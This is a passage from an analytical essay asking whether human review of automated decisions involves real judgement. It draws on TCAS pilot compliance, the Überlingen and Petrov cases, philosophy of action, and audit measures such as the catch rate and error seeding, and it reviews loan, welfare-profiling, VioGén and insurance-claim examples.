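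That is only about a second faster than the pilot response assumed in the standard. The larger difference is that real pilots often don't respond that way. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. They found 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and judged most of them in two ways. Method A tests whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. Method B allows for the pilot's five seconds to respond and for the limit on acceleration, so it also credits pilots whose aircraft are still approaching that speed.

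| Response eight seconds after the advisory | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Included in "too weak" | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The two methods differ most in how they count opposite responses. Under Method A, an aircraft still climbing after an instruction to descend counts as going the wrong way, even if the pilot has begun to slow the climb. Michalski and Drozdowski think this method may count too many responses as opposite. By either method, at most about a third of pilots responded correctly to advisories to climb or descend. Most also stuck with their first reaction. Of the pilots whose climb advisory was still in force at 12 seconds, 78 per cent were responding as they had at eight seconds.

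The timing in these figures is imprecise because the researchers received the radar data in four-second steps. Some of the aircraft may have flown the advisory on autopilot, in which case human pilots did worse than the table suggests. The researchers also didn't look into why pilots failed to comply.

Pilots themselves report fewer failures. *TCAS RA Survey* estimates from their answers that they do not follow about 11 per cent of advisories. This is close to the 10 per cent of missing or opposite responses under Method B, so pilots may not notice their weak responses, or may not count them as failures. In 45 per cent of the failures they reported, the pilots had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it, and decided not to follow the advisory. These pilots made a judgement using evidence from outside the output. But sight can't fully explain the failures, because pilots should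 find it easier to spot other aircraft at low altitude, and Michalski and Drozdowski found that they often failed to follow advisories at high altitude too.

Even a response that airlines train pilots to give automatically doesn't stay automatic without practice, which an autopilot doesn't need. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, EUROCONTROL and IATA's summary of a survey of 3,800 pilots, recommends regular simulator training with realistic scenarios and no advance warning.

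The case for the autopilot is therefore mainly about consistency. In a modelling study, the SESAR Joint Undertaking found that automatic responses within four seconds made flying safer at every rate of pilot compliance it assumed. But automation doesn't remove the pilot's influence. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, reported full compliance in 68 per cent of their runs. Automating the response raised that share, but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", in which an aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. Perhaps pilots intervened when the autopilot seemed to be taking them towards the other aircraft. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, requires in its position paper *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that pilots can still fly the advisory by hand.

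### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided at almost 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels with a crew of two, and the other was a Tupolev 154 taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, cockpit recordings, stored TCAS data, radio and radar.

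Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic. Seven seconds later, the Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. As he finished speaking, the Tupolev's TCAS announced "climb, climb" and the Boeing's announced "descend, descend". The Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the nose down. The copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot pulled back briefly, but the controller repeated his instruction and the pilot pushed forward again. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS issued an instruction to climb more steeply, and the copilot pointed this out too.

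Meanwhile, the Boeing's commander had switched off the autopilot and started to descend about two seconds after his advisory. He reacted faster than the automated system did in the Toulouse trials, but he entered the descent gently, taking 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, compared with about three under the standard. Both aircraft were now descending towards the same point.

The Boeing's commander did roughly what an autopilot would have done. The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions and a few seconds to choose between them. They discussed the conflict, which looks more like judgement than anything the Boeing's crew did, although the instructor may simply have had a standing policy of deferring to controllers. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' finding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

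The BFU found the regulations on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to conclude that the Tupolev's crew broke a clear rule. The BFU also faulted the controller, who noticed the danger too late, and his employer, which had tolerated a single controller working at night. According to MiGFlug, the pilots' guide to TCAS called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS advisory now takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) presents the company's autopilot function as a further response to the accident.

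The function might not have saved these two aircraft. It flies the advisory only if the autopilot is on, and the Tupolev's crew, who were following the controller, switched off the autopilot's control of pitch in the same second that the advisory arrived. It would not have helped on the Boeing either, because an autopilot would have descended as the commander did. Unlike an autopilot, however, the commander could in principle have heard the controller telling the other aircraft to descend, because both crews were on the same radio frequency.

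### Petrov

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. The satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to assess such warnings and report them to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm.

Petrov later said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Still, he put the odds that the warning was real at about even. Investigators later attributed it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. In a 2013 BBC interview, Petrov said his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed that someone else on that shift might have raised the alarm.

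A direct link from the satellites to the high command would have passed the warning on as real, and so would an officer who treated every warning alike. This would not necessarily have led to war, since his superiors would still have had to decide and might have waited for the radar. But they would have had only a few minutes to decide, after receiving a confirmed warning. Petrov also left a poor record of what he did. He said that his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

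Petrov and the Tupolev's crew both departed from a machine's output, with opposite results. It would be too simple to say that he judged well and they judged badly. Suppose a share *e* of outputs is wrong. A person departs from wrong outputs with probability *a* and from right ones with probability *b*. Following a wrong output does harm *H*, and departing from a right one does harm *K*. The power to depart then does more good than harm if

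*e* × *a* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *b* × *K*.

Suppose that following a wrong output does as much harm as departing from a right one, and that a person departs from half of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the right ones. If 1 output in 100 is wrong, then in 10,000 cases the person corrects 50 errors and causes 990. If 99 in 100 are wrong, the same person corrects 4,950 and causes 10. Warnings of a nuclear attack are closer to the second example, because real attacks are rare. TCAS advisories are closer to the first, if the system works as designed.

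The two outputs also differed in how much they depended on other people. The Tupolev's TCAS had coordinated its advisory with the Boeing's, so "climb" was safe partly because the other crew would descend. The Tupolev's crew could not see this coordination and disrupted it by descending. Petrov had no such partner, and nobody else's safety depended on his passing on a false warning.

### Whose act is it?

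The Boeing's commander pushed the control column two seconds after a recorded voice told him to descend, so he can hardly have deliberated. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a movement something he did rather than something that happened to him, like a sneeze. On the standard view, an action is a movement that the person's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. Habits are hard to fit into this view, because the loan officer may have no thoughts about the applicant when he clicks out of habit.

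In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it while it happens. In his example, a driver whose car is coasting downhill may be happy with its speed and direction and do nothing, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready and able to intervene. Guidance doesn't require much thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts another of Frankfurt's examples, a spider that directly controls its movements as it walks across a table.

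By this standard, the officer's click is his own act, because he would stop if the button stuck or the scores all fell to zero. He guides the click as the driver guides the car. But he is ready to intervene only in response to what he can see on the screen, and he isn't watching for anything that would show the refusal to be wrong. An act can therefore be a person's own even when he hasn't judged the case.

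Bill Pollard takes a similar view of habits, arguing that habitual actions are repeated and automatic but still the person's own, because the person can intervene in them as they happen. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds fault with existing versions of this theory and prefers Elizabeth Anscombe's approach. In *Intention* (1957), she held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, one that the person can answer without observing what they are doing. The officer passes this test as well. If someone interrupts him, he knows at once that he is refusing loans, and that he is doing so because the scores are under 640.

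Peter Railton, in *Practical Competence and Fluent Agency* (2009), argues that we shouldn't expect deliberation behind every action, because deliberating is itself an action. If every action needed prior deliberation, people would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and would never get started. Skilled people often respond to reasons directly. An experienced driver eases off when a ball rolls into the road, before forming the thought that a child may follow it. The officer clicks just as fluently, but he responds only to the score, while the driver responds to almost anything that matters on the road. The problem is that the officer responds to so little, and thinking harder about the same score wouldn't help.

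John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza make this idea more exact in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and be capable of leading the person to act differently in response to at least some of them. A habit can meet these conditions. Whether the officer's habit does depends on what would make him stop. It responds to more than the score if a tearful applicant at his desk would make him open the file, but it barely responds to reasons if only something as drastic as a fire alarm would stop him.

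Suppose the bank has secretly disabled the "approve" button, and the officer, who never tries to press it, keeps refusing applications. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have done anything else, as long as the obstacle played no part in what they did. That suggests the officer is still responsible for the refusals. But Frankfurt's later account of guidance requires a person to be able to intervene, and the officer can't. Di Nucci argues that the two positions are incompatible for this reason. Fischer and Ravizza avoid the conflict by looking only at the mechanism that produced the action and asking how it would respond to reasons if nothing blocked it. Their answer may settle what the officer is responsible for, but it doesn't help the applicant, who needs someone able to approve the application.

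### Actions that machines can copy

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish two kinds of action to explain why machines can take over some human work so easily. An action is "mimeomorphic" if people try to perform it with the same behaviour each time, or don't care about the variations, as with a military salute. It is "polimorphic" if the right behaviour depends on the social situation. A greeting, for example, might be a nod, a hug or a long letter, and a nod might also be a bid at an auction. A machine can do all that other people need from a mimeomorphic action by reproducing its movements. This doesn't work for a polimorphic action like greeting, because no fixed set of movements amounts to a greeting.

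Refusing every score under 640 is mimeomorphic, meaning that it can be done the same way each time. Assessing a loan application is polimorphic, meaning that the right behavior depends on context, since the same card statement can count for one applicant and against another. A loan officer who stops reading applications and starts refusing them by score has changed the kind of action he performs, and software can fully copy only the second kind. Airlines have tried to make pilots' response to TCAS collision alerts mimeomorphic so that the other aircraft's crew can rely on it, which is also why Airbus could have the autopilot perform it.

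Collins and Kusch's distinction concerns what a machine could reproduce, regardless of how much attention the person gives the action. A mimeomorphic action therefore need not be automatic in the psychological sense. A new recruit concentrates hard on a salute, which is mimeomorphic, while old friends greet each other without thinking, although greeting is not.

### Is the person merely a component?

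On the opposing view, an officer who clicks automatically is just a slow and expensive part of the machine. Alan Turing described such a role in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he explained digital computers by comparing them to human computers. These were clerks who did calculations by hand and were supposed to follow fixed rules, with no authority to depart from them. If a one-line rule describes an officer's behaviour, the rule seems to capture everything that matters about it, because whatever else goes on in his head makes no difference to the applicant.

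This is right about the woman with the misreported card limit. It doesn't help her that philosophers would count the click as the officer's own act.

But the officer's behaviour on ordinary days is not enough to support this view. A one-line rule describes how he has responded to the scores he has seen so far, and he may respond differently to others. The pilots in the radar study all had the same instruction and the same duty to obey it, yet many of them responded weakly, late or not at all. An engineer would consider a component that behaved this way faulty and replace it. Some of the pilots, however, had looked out of the window and seen the other aircraft. It would be strange to call that a fault, even where they were wrong to rely on what they saw.

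Machines can also stop a process when something unexpected happens, as defenders of the component view can point out. Engineers can give software a check for zero scores, and an autopilot switches itself off under some conditions. But engineers have to choose these triggers in advance, whereas Petrov stopped because of a thought about how wars start that nobody had built into the warning system.

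Whether a person is merely a component depends on the kind of error. They are if replacing them with software that applies the same rule would not change what happens. This is true of the misreported card limit, but if every applicant scored zero one morning, the software could refuse thousands more people than the person would.

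## How to tell whether a human step contains a judgement

To tell whether a bank's loan officers judge their cases, an auditor has to check that an officer's decision can change what happens to the applicant, and that the decision depends on something besides the applicant's score. The auditor can check the first by reading the software and the rules. The second is harder to check, because an officer who is free to depart from the score may still follow it every time.

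### Real queries

Chiodo and colleagues offer a formal test of the process, based on the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine follows a fixed program, but at certain points it pauses, sends a query to an outside source (the "oracle") and continues with the answer. In their model, the machine is the decision process and the oracle is the person. The developer decides when the machine queries the person and what it does with each possible answer, but doesn't control which answer the person gives.

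Anyone who knows the program can draw a tree of everything that might happen, with a fork wherever different answers lead to different next steps. A question is a real query if the tree forks there and the branches don't all have the same set of possible final results. Suppose the bank's software prompts the officer to tick "reviewed" or "not reviewed". It refuses the loan either way, but if he ticks "not reviewed", it first shows him a reminder of the bank's policy. The tree forks, but both branches end in a refusal, so this is not a real query. A prompt to approve or refuse the loan is a real query if the software carries out his answer.

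A person can often halt the process as well. Chiodo and colleagues don't count a halt as a final result, so a button that only stops the machine doesn't make a query real. They then distinguish three kinds of set-up:

In trivial monitoring, a person is consulted during the process but is never asked a real question. They can stop the machine or let it finish, but can't change what it produces.

(b) In an endpoint action, the machine does its work, puts exactly one real query and halts, with the person's answer as the result.

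(c) In an involved interaction, the machine issues more than one real query and computes between them, often with no preset limit on the number of queries.

Each of the three set-ups has a counterpart in computability theory. A trivially monitored machine computes a total function, which gives a fixed result for each input, whatever the person thinks. The other two are reductions, which solve one problem using answers to another. An endpoint action is a many-one reduction, which allows a single question whose answer is the solution. An involved interaction is a Turing reduction, which allows any number of questions.

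Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner as their example. If a driver enters her destination and the planner shows a single route, which she can take or ignore, she is trivially monitoring it. If it shows several routes with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and she picks one, she performs an endpoint action. In the involved version, she tells the planner that she wants to visit her sibling. It asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming with her, and her earlier answers affect later questions. It may recommend taking the train, or travelling on a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

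These categories can be hard to apply. A planner that asks a driver 20 fixed yes/no questions seems to involve her, but it could in principle give her a single list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options to choose from at the end. Chiodo and colleagues therefore rank it only slightly above an endpoint action, although a driver who can answer 20 questions couldn't work through a million options.

An auditor also can't classify a question without considering the questions asked before it. Suppose a machine is trying to work out a whole number *n*, and knows only that *n* is the sum of two whole numbers, *m* and *k*. Learning whether *m* is even rules out no value of *n*. If the machine then learns whether *k* is even, it can tell whether *n* is even, so the question about *k* is a real query, but only because the machine had already asked about *m*.

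### The same answer every time

A loan officer who clicks "refuse" on every score under 640 is answering a real query, because the applicant would get the loan if he clicked "approve". The definition depends only on what the program would do with each answer, so it can't distinguish him from a colleague who reads the file.

Chiodo and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss a lender that accepts everyone above a certain score and rejects everyone below it. They say the lender has slipped back from an endpoint action into trivial monitoring, since its decisions are now a fixed function of the score. This description is sensible, and courts have reasoned similarly, but it relies on how the lender has actually answered and no longer on the tree of possible answers, in which the branch leading to approval is still open.

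Chiodo and colleagues suggest involved interaction as a remedy. A loan officer who is asked which information should replace a missing credit history can't just agree, but could still type the same reply on every file. They concede that many small interactions can hide superficial engagement, and that a machine could ask questions as pointless as "What is 1 + 1?".

They also describe an incident at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025. An AI scanner flagged two men for a further check, and staff had a real decision to make, because their check determined whether the men could enter. But it later emerged that nobody had passed a metal detector over the men, who were carrying guns. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that staff may have been tired and used to false alarms. A log would record two cases in which staff departed from the scanner's output, which could easily be mistaken for independent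 judgement.

A real query is therefore necessary for judgement but not sufficient. An auditor could test the person's behaviour by keeping the output fixed and varying the case. She could give the officer pairs of files, all with a score of 612, where one file in each pair contains a card statement showing that the score is wrong. If he treats both files in every pair alike, his answer probably depends on the score alone.

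### Time, information and authority

An auditor who can't run such an experiment can start with indirect signs, such as the time spent on each case. That time limits how much judgement there can be, as it did for the officer with 200 refusals to review in a day. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, and so would have to read 21 pages a minute.

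Different ways of working can produce the same average review time. An average of twelve seconds per case may mean that reviewers glance at every file, or that they spend ten minutes on one file in 50 and don't review the others. The second approach involves more judgement, but only for 2 per cent of the people affected.

A long review is much weaker evidence of judgement than a short review is of its absence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people who oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. An auditor could not have told from their activity or their confidence whether they had caught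 anything. They probably did exercise judgement, since a failed test could have changed what they did next, but they applied it to the wrong evidence.

The person also needs something to weigh the output against. The AEPD lists the individual's own data, the limits of the system and any relevant context that the system left out. An auditor can write down what the person sees that the system didn't use. If there is nothing to write down, that suggests the step contains no judgement but doesn't prove it, because the person may be using what they already know. Petrov, for example, relied partly on his own ideas about how a nuclear war would start.

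People who try to judge can also fail because they lack information. Chiodo and colleagues describe the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, when the alarm system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, sent a guard to look, but the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

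Formal authority is easy to check. In an AEPD example, a prison officer handles a prisoner's request for parole, and the file includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending. The officer's job description would show that he can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision. The AEPD also warns that staff may be limited in how many outputs they can dispute, or penalised for disputing them. Practical authority is harder to check because managers may never write these restrictions or penalties down. An auditor could ask what happened to the last few people who overrode the system.

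*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out similar conditions but adds self-control. A person can have the time, the file and the authority but lack the energy or courage to use them.

### Wagner's seven criteria

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects future tests of oversight to fall between simple checklists and experiments that measure whether the oversight works. Wagner's seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation are closer to a checklist.

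| Criterion | What points to quasi-automation |
|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task |
| Qualification | The person is poorly qualified for it |
| Liability | The person carries heavy legal liability if something goes wrong |
| Support | The person gets little psychological or other support |
| Adaptation | The person has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve the person |
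| Information | The person can't see all the relevant information |
| Agency | The person lacks the authority to change the decision, or rarely changes it |

Wagner's criteria are matters of degree, and Wagner sets no thresholds or weights for them. Heavy liability is one of the weaker signs that a person is only a rubber stamp. The driver of a self-driving car has heavy liability and little control, but surgeons also have heavy liability and usually exercise judgement. Support matters most in jobs such as content moderation, where people have to look at disturbing images for hours.

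The first six criteria describe the person's situation, and an officer who never opens a file could do well on all of them. Only the seventh depends on what the person does. Wagner writes that people should change decisions "on a regular basis", and that someone who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency. This criterion would identify the officer who always clicks "refuse", but it relies on the override rate, the share of cases in which a person departs from the output, which is a poor measure of judgement.

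### Three clerks

Suppose a system produces 10,000 yes/no outputs and 400 of them are wrong. Three clerks each review the whole set.

Clerk A overrides nothing, so all 400 errors remain. Clerk B overrides 300 outputs, 240 of them wrong and 60 right. She misses 160 errors and creates 60, which leaves 220. Clerk C overrides 300 outputs at random. Since 4 per cent of the outputs are wrong, he can expect to correct 12 errors and create 288, which leaves about 676.

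| | Clerk A | Clerk B | Clerk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 0 | 240 | About 12 |
| Right outputs reversed | 0 | 60 | About 288 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% | About 3% |
| Errors left | 400 | 220 | About 676 |

B and C do equally well on Wagner's seventh criterion, yet C does more harm than A, who does nothing. B and C differ in their catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the person corrects.

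A formula covers all three clerks. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of right outputs that the person reverses. Errors in the final decisions come from two sources. Wrong outputs that the person misses make up a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and right outputs that the person reverses make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Adding them gives

final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

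For clerk B, *e* is 0.04, *c* is 0.6 and *f* is 60/9,600, or 0.00625. Her final error is 0.016 + 0.006 = 0.022, or 220 cases in 10,000. For clerk C, *c* and *f* are both 0.03, because he treats right and wrong outputs alike. His final error is 0.0388 + 0.0288 = 0.0676.

The override rate, *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, counts both helpful corrections and harmful reversals. As with Petrov and the Tupolev's crew, a person improves on the system only if the corrections outweigh the reversals, which here means that more than half of their overrides must be of wrong outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting errors from a more demanding goal, "synergy", in which people correct wrong outputs and trust the system when it works well. This corresponds to a high *c* and a low *f*. The formula also assumes only two possible answers. If there are more, a person can replace one wrong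 answer with another, and the final error will be higher.

A perfect reviewer catches every error and reverses nothing else, so her override rate equals the system's error rate, *e*. If the system is right 99.5 per cent of the time, she overrides 0.5 per cent of its outputs, or 50 in 10,000. Such a low rate makes her look like a rubber stamp on Wagner's seventh criterion. If her manager therefore told her to override 5 per cent, she would have to reverse 500 outputs, at least 450 of them correct, and the final decisions would contain at least nine times as many errors as the system made by itself.

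The override rate is more useful when an auditor also knows how often the system is wrong. If *e* is the system's error rate and *r* is the override rate, the final error rate is at least the difference between *e* and *r* and at most their sum. With *e* at 4 per cent and *r* at 3 per cent, it lies between 1 and 7 per cent. Clerk B is near the bottom of this wide range and clerk C is near the top. Clerk A never overrides the system, so A's final error rate is exactly 4 per cent. Wagner's criterion therefore works best where there is independent evidence that the system makes many mistakes.

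*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often people reject or correct outputs and why, along with their training and the time they take. It warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign and recommends combining the figures with reviews of individual cases.

Even the catch rate doesn't directly measure judgement. A clerk can exercise judgement by reading every file carefully, yet catch nothing because he lacks the training to recognise the errors. Another might catch many errors without judging any case, by automatically approving every customer of the card issuer that doesn't report credit limits.

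### Finding the errors that nobody caught

Records show when a person overrides an output, but they don't distinguish accepting a wrong output from accepting a correct one. Complaints reveal only some of the missed errors, because people may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out.

An expert can estimate the catch rate by re-examining a random sample of decisions. The sample has to include agreements, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing these specifically for rubber-stamping. Clerk B's 9,700 agreements contain 160 errors, so a sample of 300 would contain about five errors. A sample of the same size from clerk A or clerk C would contain about 12. The expert can distinguish B from C much faster by sampling overrides, because 80 per cent of B's overrides were right, compared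 with only about 4 per cent of C's.

A random sample has to be large when errors are rare. If a system is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the expert has to re-examine about 10,000 cases to find 50 errors. An auditor can instead seed the reviewer's caseload with outputs she knows to be wrong, without telling the reviewer which they are, and count how many the reviewer corrects.

Suppose the reviewer corrects none of 50 seeded errors. If the true catch rate is *c* and the cases are independent, the chance of missing all 50 is (1 − *c*)⁵⁰. This falls below 5 per cent when *c* is above about 0.058, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the catch rate is below about 6 per cent. If there were only ten seeded errors and the reviewer caught none, the auditor can say only that the rate is below about 26 per cent. If the reviewer corrects 30 of the 50, the best estimate is 60 per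 cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 74 per cent.

Skitka's flight simulator experiment was in effect a test of this kind, and the students caught about 35 per cent of the wrong instructions.

The results depend on which errors are seeded. A test that used only scores of zero, and no misreported card limits, would make the reviewer look better than he is. The test also needs cases with correct outputs, or a reviewer who overrides everything will get full marks. Reviewers may become more alert if seeding makes errors more common than usual. The bank must also stop the seeded decisions from affecting real applicants.

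A reviewer who catches none of the 50 may have ignored the files, or read them and missed the errors. To find out which, the auditor can check whether the reviewer opened the files, or give him a few of the same cases with plenty of time and ask him to explain his answers. This matters because training might help a reviewer who reads the files but misses the errors, and would do little for one who never opens them.

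### Records from Poland, Spain and the United States

Organisations rarely publish catch rates, so outsiders usually have to rely on weaker evidence. They do have independent evidence about the quality of the algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers. According to GISWatch, a series of civil-society reports on digital rights, job centre staff interviewed people and entered their details into a computer. The system scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's category, or profile. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 fixed answers. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III, and that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile.

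Accurate profiles would have needed little change, but *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data on job seekers were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. They had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated decisions, cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent said that it should change.

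In a system like this, where staff had plenty of reasons to disagree, a low override rate would be a sign of obstruction or resignation. Job seekers had trouble correcting the errors themselves. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many of them from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal, although AlgorithmWatch reports that many complained under administrative law. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the scheme, which ended in 2019, to the Constitutional Court. He objected mainly that the government had decided which data the tool could use, when parliament should have done so by law.

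Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk of further violence after a woman reports her partner or former partner to the police. Officers answer a set of questions, and the resulting risk level determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to measures such as an alarm button. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the score by hand, but that a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases.

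The same figure appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of an external audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that investigates algorithms. Eticas concludes that the police are leaving the decision to the algorithm. But the two figures may come from the same source, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the Eticas report relied on limited data.

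The 95 per cent figure alone can't support this conclusion. If 5 per cent of scores are too low, officers may be correcting all of them, but if 20 per cent are too low, they miss at least three quarters. If officers can only raise scores, they can't correct one that is too high, so their review of a woman already at the highest risk level would contain no real query.

Officers raised the score even less often when they felt overworked, according to audit findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports about harm from AI. This is a better reason for concern. Women are presumably in no less danger when the police are busy, so overworked officers probably leave some scores unchanged that they would otherwise have raised. The auditors also warn that without clear instructions on when officers should intervene, a woman's score may depend on who handles her case.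 They acknowledge that their sample was not representative.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. They held her husband overnight, but he was released the next day and killed her seven weeks later. Her death doesn't prove that the rating was wrong given what the police knew, because people at low risk are sometimes attacked. The article credits VioGén with reducing repeat attacks overall. The case also doesn't show whether the officers thought about the rating before accepting it.

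An expert could learn more by re-examining a few hundred ratings that officers left unchanged, but would need access to the files. Starting in 2018, Eticas offered the Spanish interior ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times. The ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing, so in 2021 Eticas decided to reverse-engineer the system from outside.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on the claims in total. Even if a proper review took only two minutes, they could have reviewed at most one claim in 100. That would be strong evidence that doctors did not judge most of the claims, even without an override rate. It would not show how many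 of the rejections were wrong, because a simple rule can also reject claims correctly.

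## Where trust sits when nobody judges the output

A patient told that a doctor at her insurer reviewed her claim will assume that the result depended on the doctor's judgement. If the doctor signed the rejection after about a second, the result depended on other people, most of whom never saw the claim.

The woman with the misreported card limit is in the same position. When an officer clicks "refuse" because she scored 612, the refusal depends on the card issuer and the credit bureau that supplied the data, the modellers who decided how much heavy borrowing should lower a score, and the managers who set the cutoff at 640. It also depends on whoever decided that officers should follow the score, who may have been a manager or the officer himself. If he fell into the habit without anyone deciding he should, his refusals depend on that habit.

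The chain of trust goes back further than anyone at the bank could trace. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, points out that a patient who relies on her doctor also relies on the researchers the doctor has read, on their statisticians, and on the engineers who built their instruments. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* describes a similar problem for prosecutors, who must look for material that could help the defence, sometimes among millions of records. If they use AI for this, they rely on design and training choices that a private company made and may keep secret. Tony Bader, a technology executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a final signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it.

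### Relying on something and trusting it

Many philosophers follow Annette Baier in distinguishing trust from reliance. Nguyen illustrates the distinction with a lecturer whose colleague walks past the door at five to twelve every day, which the lecturer starts using as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer would feel betrayed. Baier took the possibility of betrayal as a sign of trust, and held that people can rely on objects but not trust them.

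Nguyen argues that people can also have a kind of trust in objects. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. A beginner halfway up a cliff relies completely on her rope but keeps worrying about it. An experienced climber trusts the rope and thinks about the climb. She is disposed to accept that the rope will hold and to brush aside doubts about accepting it. A strong enough reason can still make her check, but minor ones no longer do.

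The officer can agree that credit scores are sometimes wrong and still trust them in this way. Nguyen imagines a scientist who studies how unreliable memory is, but never doubts her own memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, an officer might attend a course on the limits of credit scoring and still accept every score afterwards.

However, people don't always trust the outputs they act on automatically. Lee and See (*Trust in automation*, 2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and note that workload and other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. An overloaded officer may follow a score he thinks is poor, and a frightened one may follow a score he is sure is wrong. A bank therefore can't conclude from a low override rate that its officers trust the system.

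One objection is that people who seem to trust an object really trust its makers. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, whatever she thinks of the manufacturer. A well-made score can also go wrong later, for example when a card issuer stops reporting limits. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) also extends trust to objects, along with people and the senses, and treats it as a basic stance that people need before they can form justified beliefs. Some philosophers find it odd to speak of trusting a rope, but the officer has stopped questioning the score whether or not we call that trust.

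The applicant's own trust is closer to what Baier described. She may know nothing about the score, but she trusts the bank to have someone consider her application. If she learns that the officer never opened her file, she has a complaint against people at the bank, even if the score was right.

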